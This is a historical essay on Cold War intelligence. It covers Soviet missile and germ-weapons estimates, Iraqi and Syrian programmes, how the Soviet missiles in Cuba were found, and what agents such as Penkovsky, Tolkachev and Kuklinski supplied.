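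But photographs could not show what Soviet leaders wanted. In September the agencies still believed that Moscow was aiming for several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as it could get them. The Air Force still thought large numbers of the old missile were already in place.

The correction changed what American officials were willing to say in public. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that even after a surprise attack American forces could strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The correction did much less to restrain American spending, and the United States went on to deploy about a thousand ICBMs by 1967.

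### Soviet biological weapons

American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had bombers and missiles, but not whether it had a germ weapons programme. The Soviet government had signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. When anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, it blamed tainted meat. The analysts quickly rejected that explanation, as documents collected by the National Security Archive show, and suspected an accident at a military laboratory.

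Christopher Davis, who worked on the subject in British defence intelligence, described what was known before 1989 to the American documentary series Frontline, in *Dr. Christopher Davis*. By the middle or late 1980s, he and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme, but they had "quite a lot of the bones" and little flesh. Many academics were sceptical, he said, and a government must be very sure before it accuses another of breaking a treaty. In Washington, CIA analysts suspected that Soviet scientists had begun testing new agents, but conceded that their data did not "incontrovertibly" connect those agents with the tests they had observed.

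Satellites could not reveal biological weapons the way they had revealed missiles. A launch site has a recognisable shape, but germ weapons work goes on indoors, and a plant that grows plague bacteria can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union had hidden most of its germ weapons programme in institutes that it presented as civilian biotechnology.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one such institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran the network, and its efforts to make germs more lethal and resistant to antibiotics. Davis was most alarmed that part of the programme was strategic, meaning that the Soviet Union was preparing plague and smallpox for use against whole populations rather than troops. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000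 employees at its height, with perhaps 15,000 more in separate military establishments.

Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, had a wider view, having been first deputy director of the whole organisation from 1988 until 1992, the year he defected to the United States, according to Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*. His memoir, *Biohazard*, puts the secret stores at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, some of them kept near Moscow. Davis adds that after Alibek arrived, the British and American governments were certain enough to challenge the new Russian government openly about the programme's continuation.

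Pasechnik's evidence had already changed Western policy. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the Soviet leadership chose to go on lying. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still telling his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons. But long negotiations led to the first visits by British and American experts, who went to four sites in January 1991.

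By then Soviet officials had been preparing for more than a year, since the defection, and the visitors found clean laboratories and rehearsed answers. Davis asked about dents in the door of a steel chamber that he believed had been used to test how explosives scatter germs. His hosts told him that workmen had made the dents with a hammer while fitting the door.

When a defector leaves, the other side learns roughly which secrets it has lost and can start to hide the evidence. An agent in place gives no such warning unless he is caught. A defector's knowledge is also limited by his rank and department. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions on biological warfare. Much of what they knew about the military side came from army scientists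 who talked while they worked or relaxed together. The military institutes remain closed to outsiders, so the stockpile figures rest largely on the testimony of former insiders.

### Iraq and Syria

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons, and for four years Iraqi officials denied having made any biological ones. By the spring of 1995 the inspectors had established that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied putting them into weapons.

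In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Much of what his defection exposed came from the Iraqi government, which feared he would tell everything he knew. It led the inspectors to about 150 boxes of documents and other material at his chicken farm, blamed him for hiding them, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. According to Davis, Iraq said it had readied 25 missiles with such warheads by the end of 1990.

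Kamel told the inspectors in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its biological and chemical weapons but kept some of the knowledge needed to make them again. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found that he had been broadly right about the stocks. At the time, inspectors had little reason to believe him, because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, could not properly account for them, and had already given inspectors four years of denials. His account also covered only the period up to August 1995. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 and Saddam's men killed him within days, so the American analysts who wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had such weapons could not ask him what had happened since.

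American analysts had noticed a large square building near the Euphrates in satellite pictures of Syria, but could not tell what it was for. It had no cooling tower, and Syria had disguised its outline with extra walls and a false roof. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside it during construction. They showed the top of a reactor vessel, with tubes arranged as in the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts could then also make sense of details visible from above, such as a pumping station on the river that could supply cooling water.

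The photographs still did not prove what the reactor was for. American officials were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it partly for that reason. Israel's leaders required less proof, and their aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely had been.

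### Analysts who had guessed right

Some analysts came close to the truth before the photographs and defectors arrived, a serious objection to the idea that only access could reveal it. Unlike the Americans, British analysts did not inflate their estimates of the Soviet bomber force, according to *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016). US Army intelligence argued in August 1960 that much of the evidence on Soviet missiles was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates.

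The CIA's own missile analysts were uneasy for the same reason. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 possible launch locations and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led much of the CIA's research on the subject, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. That many workers would probably have left more traces than had been found.

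This was good reasoning, and it should have moved the estimates further than it did. But it could not settle the dispute, because nobody could refute the Air Force's claim that the missiles were in the large areas no aircraft had photographed. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which, Parkinson and Potter observe, supported the short-term interests of the individual services. A large Soviet missile force helped the Air Force argue for its budget, while a small one suited the Army and Navy. A president could hardly tell whether the Army and Navy's low estimate was right or merely convenient. Even their figure for 1963 was about twice the true one.

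British suspicions about Soviet germ weapons were correct but too general to act on or to raise with the Soviet foreign ministry. Pasechnik identified the organisation involved, explained its purpose and gave first-hand detail, which made Britain and the United States confident enough to protest and press for visits.

The UN inspectors' work on growth medium is a better example of reasoning that got results, since it forced an admission from Iraq before Kamel defected. But the inspectors reasoned from import figures they had collected themselves, and Iraq admitted only what it could no longer explain away. It denied having filled any weapons until after Kamel, who had run the programme, defected to Jordan.

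## Location: how the Soviet missiles in Cuba were found

The UN inspectors in Iraq could draw conclusions from imports of growth medium because they knew roughly how much the country's hospitals needed. In the summer of 1962 American analysts had plenty of figures on Soviet shipping to Cuba and could see that Moscow was arming the island on an unprecedented scale. But they could not tell from the number of ships whether the cargo included ballistic missiles that could hit American cities, or where in Cuba such missiles might be.

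Nikita Khrushchev decided in May 1962 to send five missile regiments to Cuba. As Caddell describes, the planners named the operation Anadyr, after a region in the Soviet Far East, and issued some crews with Arctic gear. Soldiers loaded and unloaded the ships at night, and their officers passed sensitive messages on paper or by word of mouth, which left little to intercept. The Soviet government also lied to its own ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, who unknowingly misled the Americans.

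### The estimate of 19 September

Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a post-mortem for the agency's director, traced what the CIA knew week by week. On 9 August the CIA told President John F. Kennedy that about 32 ships had taken part in the build-up since mid-July, at least half of them probably carrying arms. On 29 August a U-2 photographed launch sites in western Cuba for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had shot down Francis Gary Powers over the Soviet Union. A month later the CIA had counted more than 100 voyages by Soviet cargo ships, about 85 of them probably carrying military equipment.

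On 19 September the heads of the intelligence agencies approved, without dissent, a joint estimate of what the build-up was for. They concluded that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognised that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but wrote that putting them there "would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely.

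According to Caddell, the aircraft, the anti-aircraft missiles and the secretive cargoes with false manifests fitted a purely defensive build-up just as well as one that included nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, and as far as Washington knew it had never stationed ballistic missiles abroad. Suppose an analyst in August saw a 10 per cent chance that ballistic missiles were coming. Suppose also that the Soviet Union would certainly protect such missiles with SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, but had a 90 per cent chance of sending SA-2s even if it only meant to defend Castro. Finding the SA-2s would then have raised the probability of ballistic missiles from 10 per cent to 11.

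Kent, who headed the board that had drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that the drafters had no direct evidence, so they relied on the pattern of Soviet foreign policy. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises, they must have known how strongly Americans felt about Castro, and the risk looked enormous. Kent admitted that the board "came down on the wrong side", but argued that no method would let estimators foresee when an opponent is about to make a dramatic mistake.

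His critics thought the drafters could have reasoned better. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, pointed out that they never tested their assumption that Moscow understood American feelings about Castro. They also seem not to have considered that Khrushchev might expect the missiles, once operational, to deter the American attack that the drafters thought they would provoke. Lehman objected that in August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. This showed that the Soviet Union would risk a clash with an American ally, though Lehman conceded that the risk was far smaller than in Cuba.

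Attention to the Indonesian case might have made the agencies less confident, but it could not have revealed what was in the ships. Kent himself separated facts that somebody knows from matters that nobody has yet decided, much as Treverton later separated puzzles from mysteries. The estimate treated the missiles as a question about future Soviet policy, but the deployment was already a fact that the Soviets were keeping secret. By the day the agencies approved the estimate, missile equipment had been on the island for more than a week, and the first convoys had probably reached the launch sites.

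### McCone's inference

John McCone, the director of central intelligence, correctly guessed that the Soviet Union was sending missiles to Cuba. In *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, a memorandum written at the end of October, he recalled telling a meeting on 10 August that the mysterious cargo might include medium-range ballistic missiles, or might be electronic equipment for use against the American launch site at Cape Canaveral. Later in August he argued to Kennedy that the Soviets were sending missiles. The Americans had established the year before that the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, and McCone thought Khrushchev would want to make up the difference.

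The SA-2 sites strengthened McCone's suspicion. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) quotes his reported reaction: "They're not putting them in to protect the cane cutters." He had left Washington on 23 August to get married, six days before the U-2 photographed the first sites, and he sent his deputy a series of cables from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. He believed the sites were meant to stop American planes from photographing the island, and on 10 September he wrote that he could see no other reason for such extensive and costly defences. Ten days later, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he added that a missile base would give Moscow a powerful bargaining counter elsewhere in the world.

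McCone persuaded almost nobody. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and many of his colleagues thought him too suspicious of the Soviet Union. He had also hurt his case by proposing, at about the same time, that the United States fake a provocation at its Guantánamo base as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Kent later said that even if McCone had stayed in Washington to argue, the whole intelligence board and the president's four most important experts on the Soviet Union would have opposed him.

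McCone's listeners also had a reasonable basis for doubting him, because he had no evidence that they did not have too. He gave more weight to the missile imbalance, while they gave more to Soviet caution. Some of his reasoning was also wrong. According to a Soviet general whom Holland cites, the SA-2s were there to protect the ballistic missiles from air attack, and commanders were not allowed to switch on the full system against reconnaissance aircraft until late October. Khrushchev expected camouflage to hide the missiles from the air.

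McCone and his opponents made the same mistake about timing. The first missile equipment had already landed in Cuba when McCone cabled on 10 September that he expected the ballistic missiles to come only after the air defences were complete. Senior officials who took the danger seriously made the same assumption, which suggested that they had several weeks before the missiles arrived.

With hindsight, the SA-2 sites also offered a clue to the missiles' location. Lehman noted that the two earliest groups of sites surrounded the areas in western and central Cuba where Soviet engineers were about to build. But SA-2s later appeared around most of the island, as they would have in a general defence of Cuba, so an analyst could hardly have picked out a particular valley from their positions. McCone's inference was most useful as a reason to look, and on 7 September he cabled his deputy to urge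 frequent reconnaissance flights.

### The gap in U-2 coverage

Since the spring, American U-2s had flown the length of Cuba and back twice a month. The SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles made these flights dangerous, and two incidents elsewhere made them a diplomatic embarrassment. On 30 August a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace for nine minutes, and about ten days later another, flown by a pilot based in Taiwan, disappeared over China.

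On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent three questions to the committee that planned the flights and asked for answers within half an hour. One was whether anyone involved in the planning might want to provoke an incident. Bundy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, believed that the CIA had trapped Kennedy into the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and did not intend to let it happen again. At a meeting that afternoon, Rusk argued that Cuba was narrow enough to photograph from offshore. When the experts answered that such flights would miss the interior, Rusk reportedly said, "Well, let's just give it a try."

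The CIA had wanted two long flights over the parts of the island it had not yet covered. McCone's deputy, Marshall Carter, settled for four short ones, two offshore and two making quick passes over small areas well away from the known SA-2 sites. Lehman found no record that anyone at the meeting mentioned ballistic missiles.

Bad weather then delayed the flights. Because flights were so hard to get approved, the CIA avoided wasting them by launching a U-2 only when the forecast was for less than 25 per cent cloud. The four flights took 26 days to complete, and the weather over the target areas was bad on 20 of those days. A Corona satellite also passed over western Cuba in early October, but there was too much cloud, and its camera could not have identified a missile site even in clear weather.

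Lehman reckoned that a U-2 could have photographed recognisable missile equipment near San Cristóbal, about 60 miles west of Havana, from 17 September. The Americans found it on 15 October, four weeks later. Clouds would have caused some of that delay even without the restriction on U-2 flights. The mistaken estimate cannot have caused the restriction, because the agencies approved the estimate nine days after the White House meeting, and Lehman found no sign that anyone later used it to argue against flying. But the agencies had already predicted on 1 August that Soviet military aid would remain defensive, and that expectation made four cautious flights look sufficient.

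### From rumours to an area on the map

People were reporting Soviet missiles in Cuba before the Soviet Union had sent Castro any weapons. CIA files contained 211 reports of missiles or related activity from before 1962, and Lehman wrote that every one was false or a misreading of something else. In *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, the CIA historian Keeley (2022) mentions a figure of about 3,500 supposedly inaccurate reports for 1961 and 1962, but objects that many of them correctly described anti-aircraft or short-range missiles. No report of a ballistic missile before September 1962 could have been right, because there were none on the island.

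The CIA's missile analysts were used to discounting eyewitness reports of missiles in Cuba. Sidney Graybeal, who led the agency's missile and space division, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that there had been about a thousand, and that in nine out of ten the witness had described something too small to be an offensive missile. The analysts also knew the story of Graham Greene's *Our Man in Havana*, in which British intelligence believes invented reports of secret weapons in Cuba. Lehman cited it as one reason they wanted to be doubly sure.

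Since August the analysts had been under orders to publish nothing about missile bases until the photo interpreters had checked it. This was a sensible precaution while aircraft were covering the whole island. But after 10 September no aircraft were photographing western Cuba, so reports from there had to wait for a check that could not be made. Few if any of the analysts were cleared to know the flight plans, so they could not tell that no new photographs were coming.

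The missile equipment began arriving at the port of Mariel on 7 or 8 September. On 12 September a witness in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas. When questioned, the witness compared them to the SS-4, a Soviet missile with a range of about 1,100 miles. The CIA circulated the report on 21 September, two days after the agencies had approved their estimate. On 17 September another witness saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, and that report arrived on the 27th. Informants inside Cuba mostly had to use secret writing, and refugees could report what they had seen only after they had escaped and reached an interrogator.

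Hundreds of witnesses had reported a "missile", which told the analysts almost nothing, but the new reports contained details that an anti-aircraft missile could not explain. Keeley puts the objects in one report at 65 to 70 feet long. Graybeal remembered another in which a trailer moving through a town late at night had to back up because it could not get round a corner. A trailer with an anti-aircraft missile would have turned easily, so this detail helped the analysts tell one kind of missile from the other. Graybeal counted five such reports that really worried him.

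Other reports were alarming but too vague to act on. An informant reported that Castro's personal pilot had boasted on 9 September that Cuba had many ramps for intermediate-range rockets and that the Americans did not know what awaited them, but the pilot gave no location. But a low-ranking observer whom the CIA had recruited for its campaign against Castro described "very secret and important work" in the mountains near San Cristóbal and gave coordinates.

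CIA analysts concluded that the two convoy witnesses had probably seen the same vehicles. The second sighting therefore added little evidence that the cargo was missiles, but it showed which way the convoy was heading. Between 1 and 3 October the analysts prepared a target card to request photographs of a roughly trapezoidal area bounded by four towns, including San Cristóbal, with particular attention to SS-4 missiles.

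CIA officers were so worried about their standing with the White House that they asked a colonel in the new Defense Intelligence Agency to make the request instead. One of the officers, Sam Halpern, told Holland he feared that officials would dismiss a request from the CIA as the work of a biased or unreliable agency.

### The flight of 14 October

McCone had returned to Washington in late September without realising how much U-2 coverage of Cuba had shrunk. In early October the head of the photographic centre showed him a map of the areas photographed since early September, and McCone "nearly came out of his chair". At a meeting on 4 October he protested that nobody had photographed western Cuba for over a month. The officials present argued about whether there had been any restriction, since none of them had put it in writing.

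On 9 October planners recommended a single quick U-2 flight over western Cuba, which Kennedy approved. CIA analysts had put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. The planners routed the aircraft over the San Cristóbal area and near an SA-2 site they thought was almost ready, to see whether it would react. Bad weather and the transfer of the mission from the CIA to the Air Force delayed the flight another five days. The transfer gave the administration a slightly better cover story if the aircraft was lost.

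Major Richard Heyser flew the mission on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Lehman records that Heyser did not follow the planned track, but by luck his course crossed it over San Cristóbal. The film reached the photographic centre the next morning. Shortly before four that afternoon, an interpreter announced that there were medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba.

The photographs showed long shapes under canvas and the equipment for raising missiles upright. Graybeal had no doubt that the missiles were offensive, but he had to decide which type they were. The interpreters could measure the shapes precisely, and the length fitted either a complete SS-3, which had a relatively short range, or an SS-4 without its nose cone. Analysts knew from Penkovsky and others that Soviet crews normally attached the nose cone later. Graybeal also reasoned that the Soviets were unlikely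 to take such a risk for a missile that could reach only the southern states when they had one that could hit Washington. He correctly identified the missiles as SS-4s, and Kennedy heard the news the next morning.

### Whether agents or the aircraft found them

Keeley argues that agents discovered the missiles and the U-2 merely confirmed them. He thinks critics should judge the agents by what they reported once there was something to see, and that by this standard the agents "could not have performed much better". He doubts that the flight of 14 October would have taken place without their reports. The government's own analysis that week supports his view. *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, a paper of 19 October by missile and photographic experts, reprinted by the State Department, states that the missiles were probably those that witnesses had reported moving into the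 area in September.

Holland calls the usual story, in which human sources overcame the restrictions on flying, "rosier-than-warranted". In his account, McCone was fighting to remove the restrictions on principle, and nobody at the decisive meeting argued for flying solely because of a suspected missile site. McCone wrote that December that it would be wrong to say the aircraft went where it did because the CIA suspected missiles there.

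Lehman's post-mortem, written a month earlier, contradicts McCone on that point. It records that the first proposal before the meeting was a U-2 flight over the suspected missile site near San Cristóbal. The target card fits Lehman's version. McCone may have been describing his own motive rather than the planners' choice of route. He didn't want flights to depend on agents' reports because he thought the U-2 should be covering the whole island anyway.

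Keeley also gives the CIA's agents more credit than the older evidence supports. He attributes the two convoy reports to agents, but Lehman wrote that they came from the refugee interrogation centre near Miami. Refugees who happened to see the convoys may have done as much to find the missiles as anyone the CIA had recruited.

The human reports determined where the aircraft went and helped get it sent. The missiles might eventually have been found without them, because on 6 October the intelligence board had recommended wide coverage that would have included the missile sites, though it did not name San Cristóbal. But that programme would have taken longer, and the officials were in no hurry to approve it. The photographs were essential for convincing anybody. Kent wrote that the ground reports should at most have led his board to soften its wording, and he doubted that any revision it could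 honestly have made would have moved senior officials to act.

### What Penkovsky contributed

Penkovsky was a Soviet military intelligence officer who photographed many secret documents for Britain and the United States. His reports in 1961 had been consistent with the lower estimates of Soviet long-range missiles. The most important documents for Cuba were complete field manuals for short-range and medium-range missiles. The CIA distributed his documents under the code name Ironbark and his other information as Chickadee, so that most readers could not connect the papers with a particular man. The Soviets arrested him on 22 October 1962, during the crisis, and executed him the following year.

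Penkovsky supplied missile manuals but did not report that missiles were going to Cuba. In another part of his interview for the National Security Archive, Graybeal explained what the manuals added. U-2 photographs of the Soviet test ranges showed what a launch site looked like. Analysts had worked out the missile's range and how heavy a warhead it could carry from telemetry, the signals that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight. Neither source revealed how an ordinary army crew would prepare the missile in a field or how long that would take. The manuals set out the procedure, in which the crew places the missile on its erector, raises it, pumps in the fuel and spins up the gyroscopes that guide it.

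When Kennedy saw the photographs on 16 October, he first asked how soon the missiles could be fired. Graybeal answered that they were not ready yet, but that once all the equipment was in place, a crew could launch one within hours. He added that he knew only how this worked in the Soviet Union. Nobody in the room could say how long the crews in Cuba would need to clean and check the missiles after their ocean crossing.

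Jerrold Schecter and Peter Deriabin called their 1992 biography of Penkovsky *The Spy Who Saved the World*. The argument for that description is that Kennedy learned from Penkovsky's manuals that he had time to look for a peaceful solution. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, rejects this in SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis*: "Not true, according to the president's advisers." He adds that some of the missiles were ready for combat two days before the Americans discovered the first site. If he is right, Graybeal's reassurance was mistaken, and Kennedy had less time than he believed.

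The events of the following days also support Fischer's view. CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), which carries the Ironbark marking, warns that the missiles "must be considered operational now". Experts completed it on 18 October, two days after Graybeal's briefing. By the government's own assessment, any time the manuals had seemed to provide was therefore gone before Kennedy had chosen a course of action. After hearing this, he kept deliberating rather than rushing into an attack, and he announced a naval blockade on 22 October.

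The manuals were still valuable, because they gave Graybeal a firmer basis for his answer than photographs and telemetry could. McAuliffe (1992), in *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*, notes that many of the evaluations of the threat drew on Penkovsky's material. But the missiles at San Cristóbal would have been plainly visible without him, and it is hard to name a decision that Kennedy would have made differently without his help. Penkovsky's material was not decisive by the test used here, because it confirmed and sharpened what the Americans could mostly see for themselves.

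Penkovsky's case also shows why analysts kept checking good sources. Graybeal told the National Security Archive that complete manuals were clearly authentic, but that much of what Penkovsky said about other missiles was secondhand. When some of the reports later became more routine, Graybeal and his superior, Herbert Scoville, discussed the change and warned Penkovsky's handlers that the Soviet authorities might have discovered him. The other side can use an agent it has identified to pass on false information, though Graybeal's doubts concerned the later reports and not the manuals.

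### What the photographs missed

After Kennedy asked about firing times, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked where the nuclear warheads were. "And we did not know," Graybeal recalled in a 1986 interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH. Penkovsky had reported that warheads travelled with missile units in the Soviet Union, but that was a general practice. McNamara needed to know the location of the particular warheads meant for Cuba, which could have been in any guarded building there or still at sea.

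Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December 1962. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), US intelligence never detected them. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invading army. American officials therefore discussed an invasion without knowing where the warheads were, how many there were or that some might be used on the beaches.

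The analysts were in much the same position with the warheads as they had been with the missiles in September. They could reason that the missiles were useless without warheads and that the Soviet Union had probably sent some. But no refugee happened to see a warhead being moved, and a U-2 could not photograph warheads kept under a roof.

### If the missiles had been found later

Raymond Garthoff, a leading historian of the crisis, has argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's choices. Holland replies that it makes more sense to ask what would have happened if the Americans had found them a little later. More cloud, a camera fault or a few more days of argument about the U-2 could easily have delayed the discovery by a week to ten days.

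Kennedy would then have seen his first photograph of the missiles at about the time his experts told him some could be fired. In reality he had several days to move from talk of air strikes to a blockade, which left Khrushchev to choose whether to use force. Restraint after such an obvious deception also helped Kennedy win over allies and world opinion. Holland thinks restraint would have been much harder if the missiles had seemed ready from the start.

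Kennedy's conduct after the warning of 18 October suggests that he might have held back anyway, although by then he had had two days to think. Holland does not predict war either, but suggests that to avoid one Kennedy might have had to accept worse terms, such as openly trading the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy did agree to remove the Jupiters, but that part of the bargain stayed secret for decades. If the Soviet missiles had been discovered on 24 October, he would have had thirteen days before the congressional elections to negotiate over missiles that his government already believed could be fired.

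## Weapons designs and war plans delivered by agents in place

A U-2 could photograph a Soviet missile in Cuba, but the Americans knew the procedure for firing it from manuals that Penkovsky had copied. An agent who stays in place for years can keep supplying complete documents of this kind, including new versions when designs or plans change.

In 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan and gave the Americans a whole aircraft to study. The Soviet Union then had to re-equip its MiG-25s, which made some of the equipment he had delivered out of date. The CIA learned about the new equipment from Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar at a research institute in Moscow.

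### How the CIA nearly turned Tolkachev away

In January 1977 Tolkachev approached an American at a Moscow petrol station and dropped a note on the car seat, asking for a confidential talk with an official. The driver happened to be the head of the CIA's Moscow office, but headquarters ordered him not to reply. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), which a retired CIA officer based on the agency's files, gives two reasons. The KGB, the Soviet security service, often sent false volunteers to expose CIA officers and get them expelled. The new secretary of state was also about to visit Moscow, and Washington wanted no incident.

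Tolkachev tried three more times by May, when he banged on the chief's car and the chief ignored him. In December he sent a letter with two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Headquarters refused again, partly because it judged that the information, though interesting, would not do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union.

The test had some logic, because the KGB might give away minor secrets to make a false volunteer convincing. Only a serious secret would be strong evidence of good faith. But Tolkachev was afraid to write down more until somebody answered him. In February 1978 he wrote down all but two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood with the missing digits while the wife of Gardner Hathaway, the CIA's new Moscow station chief, drove past.

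Headquarters finally agreed to let an officer call Tolkachev, partly because the Pentagon happened to have just asked the CIA for anything it could get on Soviet aircraft electronics. Tolkachev's wife answered the first two calls, so the officer hung up. On 1 March Tolkachev handed Hathaway 11 pages that included his name and employer, and said he would give up if this attempt failed too. An officer reached him by phone four days later. They first met on New Year's Day 1979, when Tolkachev brought 91 pages of notes.

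### Copying documents at lunchtime

Tolkachev could borrow secret papers from the institute's library as long as he returned them the same day. He took them home at lunchtime, when his wife and son were out, and photographed them with a camera clamped to the back of a chair. He could photograph more in winter, when he could hide more paper under his coat. The CIA first gave him a miniature camera, but almost all the film from it was unreadable. He produced more than 150 excellent rolls with an ordinary 35-mm Pentax by the end of 1979, and he handed over almost 200 at a single meeting in June 1980.

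In December 1979 the library started keeping borrowers' building passes, so he could not leave with the documents. For two months he photographed them in the men's toilet. Then the institute dropped the rule because the women on its staff had complained that they could no longer go shopping at lunchtime.

CIA officers also gave him lists of questions, which made him more useful than an agent who copies only what crosses his desk. Many of the questions were outside his field, so he had to sign for papers his job gave him no reason to read, and the library's cards recorded every one. He warned the CIA that any investigation would lead straight to him. The agency forged a clean card, which he swapped for the real one in March 1981.

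### What the Americans gained from Tolkachev

Tolkachev's papers described the radars and weapon-aiming systems of Soviet fighters, tests of how well the radars resisted jamming, and the newest surface-to-air missiles. In March 1979 a senior military reader reported that the material agreed with everything already known from photographs and intercepts. He added that technical collection would not have supplied the new details for many years, if ever.

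American engineers understood radar at least as well as Tolkachev did and could have listed several ways to protect a radar against jamming. But to jam a Soviet radar, they needed to know which method its designers had picked. A good laboratory could not rediscover that choice the way it could rediscover the physics that the atomic spies passed on.

According to a Defense Department memorandum of December 1979, his information made the US Air Force completely reverse its direction on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for one of its latest fighters. Another, in September 1980, described it as instrumental in shaping billions of dollars of research and development. That figure is the size of the programmes he influenced, and Royden does not give a total for the money saved.

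Military representatives at a CIA seminar in May 1979 said Tolkachev had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". By then he had met his CIA officer only twice, so the estimate covers just the start of his work.

### What the Soviet Union was stealing

The Soviet Union was also collecting Western designs, and Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, revealed the scale of the effort. His department evaluated stolen technology. In 1981 and 1982 he gave French intelligence, which called him "Farewell", thousands of pages about what the Soviet Union had obtained, what it still wanted and which officers were collecting it. Western engineers could suspect theft when a Soviet machine resembled one of their own, but they could hardly have deduced what the Soviet Union still wanted. France passed the material to the United States and later expelled dozens of Soviet officials.

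### Kuklinski and the plans for war

Ryszard Kuklinski was a colonel on the Polish General Staff and an aide to the defence minister, Wojciech Jaruzelski. In 1972, during a sailing trip to northern Germany, he offered his services to the US Army. The Wilson Center's *New Kuklinski Documents on Martial Law in Poland Released* reports that he supplied more than 40,000 pages over nine years, though The Independent had earlier reported 35,000. They included plans by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact for a war with NATO. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, considered the plans of "truly great strategic significance", according to a Wilson Center blog.

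Joan Bird, a former CIA analyst, told the meeting recorded in Wilson Center's *Assessing Warsaw Pact Military Forces* (2014) that no single document had ever contained the war plan. Analysts had pieced together its outline from several sources by about 1968, four years before Kuklinski volunteered. In a June 1968 memorandum, the CIA explained that forces already in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland would attack first, with the Czechs and Poles commanding their own troops, and that Soviet armies from the western Soviet Union would then take over the offensive. Some of this came from earlier East European informants, so it was not pure deduction. Kuklinski added detail and kept the CIA's information up to date.

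Poland opened its Warsaw Pact files in 2005. They included a detailed plan for an advance to the Atlantic, according to RFE/RL's *Poland Opens Secret Warsaw Pact Files* (2005). The Washington Times (2006) reported that Polish analysts had concluded NATO's nuclear retaliation would have wiped out Warsaw and 40 other Polish cities and towns.

### Kuklinski and martial law

Solidarity, an independent trade union founded in 1980, threatened the Communist Party's hold on Poland, and Soviet leaders pressed the government to crush it. On 4 December 1980 Kuklinski warned the CIA that 15 Soviet divisions, with Czechoslovak and East German support, would enter Poland four days later. No invasion followed, and History Ireland's *Soviet invasion?* calls the information incorrect. He had probably learned of a real plan, but Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow the day after his message and held back, a decision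 he could not yet have known.

During 1981 Kuklinski copied documents on the Polish government's preparations for martial law. Kramer (2009), in *The Kuklinski Files and the Polish Crisis of 1980-1981*, mentions one delivery of about 880 pages in June and another of 90 documents in September. Historians can now check most of the documents the CIA has released against the originals in Polish archives. Kramer is more cautious about Kuklinski's own reports, which were written in haste and sometimes contradict each other. In one, the interior minister calls martial law possibly the greatest tragedy in Polish history, while another describes him as one of the hard-liners who obeyed Moscow.

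American officials told Pope John Paul II, a Pole, about the plans, hoping he could use his influence to stop them. Kramer, citing a Russian intelligence memoir, writes that a KGB source in the Vatican found out. In early November the KGB told the Polish authorities that the CIA had the full plans. Few people had seen all of them, so Kuklinski knew the investigators would soon reach him. The CIA smuggled him and his family out that month.

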